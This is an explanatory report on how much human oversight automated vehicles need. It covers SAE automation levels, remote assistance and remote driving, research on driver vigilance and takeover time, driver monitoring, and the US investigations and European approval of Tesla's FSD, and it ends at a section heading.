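# How much human oversight an automated vehicle needs

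## What human oversight of a vehicle consists of

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does part or all of the driving. The term covers both a family car that holds its lane while the driver watches and a taxi with an empty driver's seat. Human oversight is the work people still do for such a vehicle. A person at the wheel may have to watch the road throughout, or may be free to read until an alert sounds. A company testing a new system may put an employee in the car, and a company running a taxi fleet may employ office staff who look at a vehicle only when it gets stuck. Regulators, safety assessors, manufacturers and courts have to judge which of these arrangements is enough for a particular vehicle on a particular road.

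Much of the vocabulary of vehicle automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that publishes voluntary technical standards. It first issued J3016 in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The taxonomy's six levels, numbered 0 to 5, differ in how they divide the driving between a human and a machine. SAE International advises against the words "self-driving" and "autonomous" because people apply them both to systems that need constant supervision and to systems that need none.

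### A motorway trip that meets roadworks

Suppose a woman drives from her house to a motorway and comes to roadworks near the end of her journey. Cones close her lane, temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones, and a barrier stands where the hard shoulder used to be.

A driver makes strategic decisions about where to go, when to leave and which route to take. SAE International excludes these from the "dynamic driving task", its term for the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The six parts of that task are steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and identifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and making the vehicle noticeable with indicators, lights and horn. A system can steer and brake but leave the rest to the driver. At roadworks, for example, steering is fairly easy, but recognising that yellow lines have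 replaced the white ones is hard.

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. For her car, these might be motorways in fair weather with clearly visible lane lines. In a similar example from SAE International, a Level 3 system that needs visible lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded, and carries on using a digital map and the vehicle in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system has to hand the driving back. Roadworks can also take a vehicle outside its operational design domain. The level determines who or what has to detect this, and who or what then has to deal with it.

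| Level | SAE International's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who copes when the system fails or leaves its domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who takes over on request |
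| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, which has no domain limits |

With a Level 2 system, the woman is a supervising driver. Such systems are commonly called driver assistance, although SAE International uses that name for Level 1. The system steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road. The definition of Level 2 does not require it to detect that it has left its operational design domain. It may follow the old white lines towards the cones without warning, so she has to anticipate the error and correct it.

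At Level 3 the system performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain. From this level upwards SAE International calls it an automated driving system, or ADS. The woman is now a fallback user, who need not watch the road. As the roadworks approach, the ADS issues a transition demand (J3016 calls this a "request to intervene") and keeps driving for "at least several seconds" while she takes over. Until then she must remain receptive, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring by noting that a person can become aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it. She must also react to a failure she can plainly feel, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds. If she does not respond, the car may be able to brake to a halt in its lane and switch on its hazard lights.

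A Level 4 ADS does not depend on her. It may alert her that its section of the journey is ending, but if she is asleep it brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. (The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition".) This ability is the main difference between Levels 3 and 4. Some Level 3 systems can pull over when a clear shoulder runs beside the lane, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do it every time. "Minimal" is also relative. A stop in the vehicle's own path can qualify, so where a barrier runs beside the lane, the car may end up stationary in a motorway lane. A Level 5 system would have to get through the roadworks wherever a typically skilled driver could.

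### Help from outside the vehicle

If the woman's car were instead an unoccupied Level 4 lorry, stopping at the cones might prevent a crash, but it would leave the load on the motorway with nobody on board to continue the journey.

A remote assistant can give the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In SAE International's example, a vehicle comes across unannounced construction work, a person elsewhere supplies a path around it, and the vehicle follows that path automatically. *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), by Australia's National Transport Commission, includes a more limited form of help, in which the assistant only assesses and confirms a route the ADS has suggested.

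A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a data link. SAE International does not count this as driving automation, and a person can remotely drive a vehicle that has no automated driving system, so an empty driver's seat does not prove that a computer is driving. SAE International's definition of "remote driver" also includes someone in the back seat who parks the car by holding down a button on the key. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that several other bodies reserve the term for a person outside the vehicle, which is the more useful sense here.

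The choice between remote assistance and remote driving matters at roadworks. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, compared the two for a Level 4 lorry that runs between depots, mostly on motorways. A remote driver can take over when the lorry has stopped, or while it is moving if the ADS requests this before the roadworks. On their analysis, a remote assistant can help only once the lorry has stopped, and the stop may disturb traffic and complicate the scene. Remote driving needs a faster and steadier data connection, though. Their preference for remote driving at roadworks calls for some caution, because they made a desk comparison without road trials and Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving.

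A steering wheel in the control room is weak evidence that a remote operator is driving rather than assisting. Shi and colleagues, a group from German research institutes and industry, divide the work of a driving system into sensing, planning and acting. They count a person as assisting if the vehicle uses her input for sensing or planning, and as driving if her input goes directly to the controllers or actuators that move the steering and brakes. In their example, a vehicle has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and a remote operator might turn a wheel or press a pedal to indicate whether she would go round the object or over it. If the vehicle's software treats that input as information about the object, the ADS is still doing the driving.

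Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, applies a different test in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. He asks whether the remote person's decision can harm anyone on the road. As evidence that it can, he cites a January 2024 case in which a driverless Waymo taxi ran a red light after a remote operator gave an incorrect command.

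These tests answer different questions, and the second matters more for safety. Shi and colleagues establish who is performing the driving task. They argue that an ADS within its operational design domain can check or override what an assistant tells it and will go on avoiding collisions. But they accept that an assistant may send a vehicle into an area the ADS would not have entered, perhaps past an object it had already detected, and that the ADS then cannot reliably avoid a collision. They consider continuous human monitoring mandatory in that situation. This can easily happen at roadworks, where the vehicle has stopped because it found no way through. An assistant who sends it on has no pedals, but may therefore have a job close to that of a supervising driver.

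### The human roles compared

A safety operator, used mainly in testing and early service, is an employee who sits in the vehicle, watches an ADS that is not yet ready to run unattended, and intervenes when it makes a mistake. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2019) uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The task resembles a supervising driver's, but it is a paid job, so an employer can select and train the person and limit shift length.

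| Role | What the person must notice | Who starts the intervention | How much time there is | Can the person move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Hazards, and errors by the system, without any alert | The driver | Whatever the hazard allows; there is no guaranteed minimum | Yes, with wheel and pedals |
| Fallback user | The transition demand, and obvious failures of the vehicle | Usually the ADS; the user after an obvious failure | At least several seconds after a demand; no such notice of a sudden failure | Yes, after taking over |
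| Safety operator | Hazards, and errors by an ADS under test, without any alert | The operator | Whatever the hazard allows | Yes, with wheel and pedals |
| Remote assistant | What the ADS needs to know, from camera images and vehicle data | Usually the ADS; sometimes the assistant, while monitoring | No fixed limit once the vehicle has stopped; much less if it is moving into danger | No, the ADS drives, though the assistant's answer may set it in motion |
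| Remote driver | The whole traffic scene, as the data link conveys it | The ADS, the remote driver while monitoring, or a plan made before the trip | Depends on the notice given before a takeover; while driving, whatever the hazard allows, less the delay on the link | Yes, over the data link |

More time or more control does not automatically make oversight better. The supervising driver and the safety operator have the most direct control over the vehicle, but they get no warning and no guaranteed time to respond. A remote assistant may have minutes to think but cannot press the brake pedal.

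One person can also pass through several roles in a single trip. SAE International assigns levels to individual features, so one car may have a Level 2 function for motorway driving, a Level 3 function for traffic jams and a Level 4 function for parking. The woman on the motorway may have to watch the road for half an hour, then be free to look away, then have to watch again. She needs to know at each moment whether she has to watch.

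### What a level number leaves open

A vehicle's automation level describes how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between the person and the vehicle, with a lot of human attention at Level 2 and none at Level 4. It doesn't show whether a person can do their share, so the level alone can't determine how much oversight the vehicle needs.

SAE International acknowledges that the manufacturer assigns the level and that no complete set of tests exists to verify it. In J3016, a "role" is the part a person is expected to play under the system's design, whatever they actually do. A driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback user. If every user of a Level 3 system fell asleep, the system would still be Level 3, but nobody would be available to respond to its transition demands.

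A vehicle's J3016 level also does not always show how much oversight it has. A Level 4 prototype is Level 4 with or without a safety operator at the wheel, even though the operator watches it as closely as a driver watches a Level 2 car. An ADS can call for remote assistance many times a day and remain at Level 4. It drops to Level 3 only if it depends on a person to take over when it can no longer drive.

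A higher level also doesn't mean harder or safer driving. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but driving on open roads in bad weather at Level 3 is much harder. Some people mistakenly use the levels as a safety rating, but SAE International treats them as names for categories, not a ranking by merit. It rejects the inference that a system is unsafe because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4.

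The 2021 definitions in J3016 are the ones to use for now, though a new edition may change some of the wording. J3016 was last revised in April 2021, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support among the chief changes. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to replace the ISO text that began in August 2023. The 2021 text was still ISO's published edition in July 2026, and BSI, the British standards body, listed it as "Current, Under Review" in September 2026.

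### Four questions about any arrangement

Less oversight gives users free time, saves fleet operators money on wages, and may let people who cannot drive travel alone. Passengers bear the added risk, but so do pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who may not benefit and had no say in the arrangement.

Judging whether a given amount of oversight is enough requires answering four questions in order, because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

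1. **What must the person do?** "Supervise the system" is too vague. At the roadworks a supervising driver must notice, unprompted, that the car is following the wrong lines, and must steer away before it reaches the cones.
2. **Can a person do it?** This depends on how people behave after an hour in which nothing has gone wrong, and on how quickly they can understand a scene that they were not watching. A manual cannot settle it.
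3. **Is the gain from less oversight worth the added risk?** The answer may differ between an empty lorry at night and a taxi outside a school, even with the same ADS.
4. **Does the party held responsible have the power to prevent the harm?** If the lorry hits a road worker after a remote assistant has waved it through, the candidates include the assistant, who saw the site through cameras and could not brake, and the company that designed the software and decided how long an assistant gets to look.

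## Whether a driver can supervise a car that steers itself

Most licensed drivers could probably supervise a self-steering car once, when asked, with an examiner beside them. Supervising is much harder forty minutes into a trip on which the car has made no mistakes.

### Why watching is harder than driving

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps, and asked them to press a key at each double jump. He reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists now call this the vigilance decrement. Driving by hand gives a person some protection from it, because they have to make a small correction every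 few seconds. A driver who is only supervising no longer makes those corrections, but must still notice the rare moment when the car needs them to step in.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator is left mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and taking over requires skills that fade without practice. The operator also needs those skills in abnormal conditions, when the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous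 Vehicles*, apply her argument to drivers of Level 2 vehicles, who remain legally responsible for a system they do not fully understand and have had little training to oversee.

Besides losing vigilance over time, people reasonably stop checking things that keep turning out right, which researchers call complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flight task in which an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had performed consistently were much worse at spotting its failures than those whose system had varied between good and poor. The difference disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task. This kind of complacency therefore seems to occur only when something else competes for attention, as a phone, a passenger or a worry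 usually does for a driver.

Drivers of ordinary cars also disengage over weeks of using automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film 20 drivers for a month. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that by the end, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also far more likely to take both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the results are consistent with the laboratory work.

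Even enthusiasts for the newest systems describe a demanding job for the driver. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write favourably about "L2++", a trade name for Level 2 systems that drive in cities as well as on motorways. In their account, the driver sets a destination, watches the road, understands what the car is doing and stands ready to take control instantly, although the car will usually need no help. Developers also use drivers' corrections to retrain the software. This retraining is likely to remove the most common mistakes first, leaving drivers to guard against mistakes they have never seen.

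### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable car on a closed track for about 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

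According to the researchers, these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, and by the time they realized the car would not, they had no room left to avoid the object. A test track may exaggerate the effect, since people may assume that nobody would let them have a serious crash there, and each driver met only one hazard, which the researchers had chosen to be awkward. But these drivers were watching the road, so the result still shows that watching the road is not enough.

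*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined how the design of the steering affects a driver's corrections, and whether drivers can tell how well they are doing. In a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel, 24 people drove a two-lane rural road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h and they had no pedals, so they could only steer. In each of eight automated trials, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and would cause a collision unless the driver intervened.

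Half of these trials used shared control, in which the driver and the automation both push on the wheel continuously and the driver feels the automation's intended steering as a force. The other half used traded control, in which the automation steers alone until the driver pushes harder than a small threshold. It then gives way completely, and resumes steering once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

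Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later under traded control than under shared control, and came closer to a collision. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because George and colleagues used a different signal in each mode to detect the driver's reaction. Drivers who reacted later said they felt more in control, the opposite of what the team had expected. Complacency explains this poorly, since shared control produced both quicker reactions and a greater sense of control. The team suggests instead that a late, large correction may feel more like being in control than an early, slight one. Drivers' sense of responsibility had no clear relation to how often they took over or how far they moved the car off its planned path. In written answers, some participants reported feeling less responsible on monotonous stretches.

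A driver's sense of being in control is therefore poor evidence that they are supervising well. But George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary, and their participants were students and researchers aged 23 to 36. The conditions also made supervision easier, because the drivers were told to expect failures and met one in every trial. The experiment could not show how well drivers supervise after weeks without a failure.

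### How a better system could cause more crashes

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles, and drivers catch 99% of these mistakes in time. The remaining 1% cause a crash every 500,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 50,000 miles. Drivers now go years without seeing one, and they catch only 80%. The remaining 20% cause a crash every 250,000 miles, so crashes are twice as frequent even though the software makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes.

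These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system. Dividing the miles between mistakes by the share that drivers miss gives the miles between missed mistakes.

| System | Miles between dangerous mistakes | Share drivers catch | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | 99% | 500,000 |
| Improved, drivers as alert as before | 50,000 | 99% | 5,000,000 |
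| Improved, break-even point | 50,000 | 90% | 500,000 |
| Improved, drivers much less alert | 50,000 | 80% | 250,000 |

As the break-even row shows, making mistakes ten times rarer improves safety as long as drivers don't become ten times as likely to miss them. If the share of mistakes drivers catch fell from 99% to 95%, the improved system would still be twice as safe as the original. Better software can therefore make the car safer even when drivers catch a smaller share of its mistakes, but nobody can tell by how much without measuring that share.

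The example also assumes that every missed mistake causes a crash and that all crashes are equally serious. It leaves out crashes that the system prevents by correcting human errors and those that drivers cause by intervening when they should not. It also treats the remaining mistakes as being as hard to catch as the ones the engineers removed. They could be harder to catch if they arise in scenes that confuse people too, or easier if the software fails only in ways that are obvious from the driver's seat.

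To test it, a manufacturer would need to count the mistakes that drivers caught as well as those that led to crashes. Crash reports alone can't settle the question because they contain only the failures of supervision. Cars already record when a driver takes over. Engineers could replay each takeover in simulation to estimate whether a crash would have followed, then compare catch rates across software versions and between new and experienced users. If the catch rate held steady as mistakes grew rarer, the worry would be misplaced. Victor and colleagues' track test found a catch rate of about 72%, but only for one difficult situation after half an hour of faultless driving. That result makes a figure like 80% conceivable but doesn't show that it is typical.

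### What driver monitoring detects and what it misses

Manufacturers try to hold the catch rate up with driver monitoring, which usually works in stages.

The oldest method of monitoring drivers checks for hands on the wheel. A sensor either measures the slight twisting force that a resting hand applies or detects touch, as a phone screen does. Newer cars add a camera that follows the driver's head and eyes to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road. The camera is usually infrared so that it works at night. If either check fails for too long, the car shows a message, then adds sounds or vibrations and makes them more insistent. A driver who keeps failing the checks loses the use of the system for a while. Some cars slow to a stop if the driver doesn't respond.

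Tesla sells two Level 2 systems, the older Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, sensors in cars with FSD in Europe check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver is inattentive, the car gives a series of signals, and if the inattention persists, it temporarily locks the driver out of FSD.

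| Stage | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Absent hands, or hands applying no force | A driver who is looking elsewhere; a weight hung on the wheel; a light grip, which can look like no hands |
| Gaze camera | Eyes or head turned away; often closed eyes | A driver who is looking at the road and thinking of something else |
| Escalating warnings | Whether the driver responds to the warning | Whether the driver understands the traffic, or only wants the noise to stop |
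| Lock-out | Repeated inattention | A driver who always responds just in time |

Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and a test version of FSD. Participants said the hands-on-wheel check was easy to get around or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they did not know its limits.

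In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, considering how well each monitored the driver, how quickly and insistently it issued reminders, and what it did if the driver did not respond. It rated none good, Lexus's Teammate acceptable, two others marginal and eleven poor, including Autopilot and the version of FSD available then. The ratings don't measure crash rates, and manufacturers have since changed their software.

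Drivers adapt to the safeguards too. In a September 2024 IIHS study, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. The drivers received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. In about half the cases, they already had a hand on the wheel, but the car had not registered enough force. Over the weeks, they learned when the first reminder would come and how to respond, and fewer warnings escalated. This was an improvement by the system's measure, but the drivers also looked away and did other things more as they got used to the timing.

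Driver monitoring still misses some extreme lapses. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The footage shows that a driver can sleep with the system running, at least for a time. It doesn't show how common this is, because it leaves out drivers who stayed awake.

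Gaze monitoring is still a clear improvement on hand sensing alone, because it can detect a driver who is looking at a phone. The safety operator of an Uber test car was watching a video on her phone before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Gaze monitoring helps much less with drivers like those who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment, who would have passed both the gaze and hand checks until impact.

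### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

A car that keeps its distance and stays in its lane could in principle prevent more crashes than inattentive supervision causes.

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared crash reports and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models with different levels of equipment. In July 2024 they reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what simpler safety features already achieved. IIHS's president, David Harkey, described partial automation as a convenience, like power windows or heated seats. There is much stronger evidence for automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only when a crash is imminent and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, in which automatic braking combined with a collision warning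 cut rear-end crashes by about 50% and rear-end crashes with injuries by 56%.

A finding of "no convincing evidence" of a benefit does not show that there is no benefit. The cars in these comparisons had earlier systems than those on sale in 2026, and insurance claims do not usually record whether the driver had switched the system on. A modest benefit or harm on motorways might not show up in such data.

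In its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, against one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it. But owners use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes per mile are less frequent whoever is driving. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall showed that adjusting earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age removed most of the apparent advantage. A fair comparison would need crash rates for similar drivers on the same kinds of road, with and without Autopilot, which Tesla's published totals don't provide.

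The debate has since moved to FSD. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a comparison between recent Teslas without FSD and test vehicles with it, both driven in Europe. RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, which is slightly more cautious than its first explanation, where it called FSD safer because of its strict monitoring. Neither version directly compares FSD with drivers who steer for themselves and have automatic braking as a backup, which is the alternative most people have. The test vehicles' drivers may also have been more alert than the average owner.

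The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, makes the same point in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*. It argues that independent research has found no benefit from such systems beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires, and that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety. ETSC is a campaign group, but its first claim matches what IIHS found for earlier systems. The news agency Reuters has also questioned Tesla's figures. Its May 2026 investigation of Tesla's safety claims drew partly on interviews with nine Tesla data labellers and a former self-driving engineer, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*.

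### UN Regulation 171 and hands-off driving

In Europe, a vehicle authority must approve a driver assistance system before anyone can sell it. The main regulation for the more capable systems is UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", roughly Level 2. The driver stays responsible throughout, and the car must check that they remain engaged. The original version of the regulation required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

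In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed a broader set of rules. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car may now start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without asking the driver to confirm it. On motorways it may do so while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but on all other roads, including city streets, the driver must keep their hands on it. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead.

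ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road without being ready to act, and that eye-tracking cameras cannot detect the difference. It expects drivers to pay less attention as the systems grow more capable, while the law still holds them fully responsible for intervening within a split second. It also objects that the EU has no central agency to collect and investigate crashes involving these systems, whereas American manufacturers must report theirs to NHTSA.

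There is a reasonable case for the changes. Hands resting on a wheel are weak evidence of attention, and a driver who has to approve every lane change may soon do so by habit. A rule that allows hands-off driving only with gaze monitoring could replace a weak check with a stronger one. RDW argues similarly that Tesla's system takes over more of the driving than its rivals do, but also monitors the driver more strictly. Several manufacturers plan to sell similar systems, so a common standard may be preferable to a series of special permissions.

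The experiments partly support each side. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though they had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This supports ETSC's doubts about gaze monitoring, but it also suggests that going back to hands-on rules wouldn't solve the problem. George and colleagues found that corrections were quicker when the driver and the car steered together, which involves the driver more than resting a hand on the wheel does. Neither version of Regulation 171 described here requires shared steering.

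Letting the car start manoeuvres without confirmation seems the more worrying change. A driver who asks for a lane change has at least judged it safe. When the car starts one unprompted, the driver must work out what it is doing, check the mirrors and decide whether to stop it while it is already changing lanes.

### American investigations and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates afterwards. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks.

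When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it published an analysis of 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough data. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Unlike many drivers in laboratory experiments, these drivers had time to respond but did not use it. NHTSA opened another investigation the same month into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because crashes had continued in cars with the update. In a well-known 2019 case, a Florida driver was reaching for a dropped phone when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, killed Naibel Benavides. A jury held Tesla partly liable in 2025.

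In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by rolling through stop signs. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare and fog, one of which had killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations. The agency had collected dozens of reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). By December 2025 the number of complaints had risen from 58 to 62.

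Tesla responds that it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times. Many of the drivers in these incidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Both statements can be true, because a driver supervising a Level 2 system has to catch errors that come without warning. A failure rate can't be calculated from 62 complaints among 2.9 million vehicles, since most drivers who correct the car's mistake probably never report it.

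Both FSD investigations were still open in June 2026, according to ETSC's letter to ministers, which says the earlier one concerns a failure to warn the driver. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deadly crashes from federal filings that list one of the systems as engaged. "Engaged" does not mean that the system caused the crash. NHTSA publishes these records with parts blacked out, so an outsider often can't judge whether a competent supervisor could have prevented a crash.

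### European approvals of Tesla's system

RDW approved Tesla's FSD in the Netherlands in April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. The system went further than the UN rules. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that authorities could already approve hands-off driving on motorways, but that similar systems require hands on the wheel on other roads. Tesla's system does not, and its speed control can also adapt to the surrounding traffic in a way that existing rules do not provide for. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to exceed even the expanded version of Regulation 171. RDW therefore used an exemption in EU law for new technology, which gives a provisional approval in one country. Other countries may recognise the approval, as Lithuania and Estonia had done by May, and the member states can vote to extend it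 to the whole EU.

RDW bases its case on more than 18 months of assessment. It did over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and it used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. After the approval, it required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June it announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no relevant incidents.

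That figure is encouraging evidence about the software but weak evidence about supervision. It averages about 600 kilometres per car over about two months. Most Dutch owners were still new to the system, and drivers in the IIHS field trial took weeks to become disengaged. In the illustrative example above, even the original system went 8,000 kilometres between dangerous mistakes. The same count after two years, including takeovers, would be far more informative.

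American experience is only a rough guide to the European system. RDW points out that European and American cars run different software and that the two versions are not directly comparable. This equally weakens American investigations as evidence against the European system and Tesla's American mileage as evidence for it.

Other regulators also had doubts. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, drawing on emails that Reuters obtained, reported that a Swedish official was surprised the system could exceed speed limits. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really offering hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, but a Danish official was impressed by how the system handled rush hour in Copenhagen. In June, as ETSC noted, Reuters also reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW has in effect replied that it checked how Tesla collected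 its data, had its own experts review the statistics and did not rely on the manufacturer alone. Outsiders can't verify this, because the type-approval file contains commercial information that RDW does not publish.

The objection about speed led to a lower speed margin, which Tesla requested and RDW approved in November. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the software may now exceed a limit by no more than 10%, so its ceiling on a 100 km/h road fell from 150 to 110 km/h. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, for the car's display and manual. The new name is sensible because 42% of regular Autopilot users in a 2022 IIHS survey said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, and the name "Full Self-Driving" was unlikely to correct them.

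At the start of December 2026, the EU had not yet decided whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France would vote in favour. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, also written before the December meeting, reported that the European Commission still required further safety changes before any approval. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that after a vote in favour, the Commission would have to propose matching amendments to Regulation 171, which would open the way to hands-off city driving for every manufacturer.

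## How much time a person needs to take back control

The user of a Level 3 car does not have to watch the road, a task that supervising drivers do badly. This fallback user may answer emails or watch a film until the automated driving system (ADS) prompts them to take over. British law calls this person the user-in-charge, according to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a study published by the British government. Taking back control is difficult because the user has not been paying attention to the road and the car may be travelling at 36 metres per second.

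### From the alert to a steady car

Suppose the woman from the motorway example is writing an email at 130 km/h when the ADS detects roadworks ahead and issues a transition demand. She has to look up at the road and work out which lane is closing and where the other traffic is. Then she has to decide what to do, take the wheel and do it. Her steering may be unsteady for a while, and she may not yet know what is behind her. If she does nothing, the ADS has to stop the car.

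Most research measures only the first part of this sequence, from the demand until the person steers, brakes or switches the system off. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of this interval in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Since those are group averages, individual times must have varied even more. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread of times. People took longer if they had a phone or tablet in their hands or were looking at something other than the road. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, if the alert used sound or vibration, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

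Urgency explains much of the difference between studies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulator at about 113 km/h and asked them to resume control with no hazard ahead and no deadline. With nothing else to do, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they had been reading, the median rose to 6.1 seconds and the range was about 3 to 21. A transition demand on an open motorway doesn't look like an emergency to the driver, so these times may be closer to how long an ordinary owner would take, though some of the slow participants could no doubt have been faster in an emergency.

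### Touching the wheel and driving well

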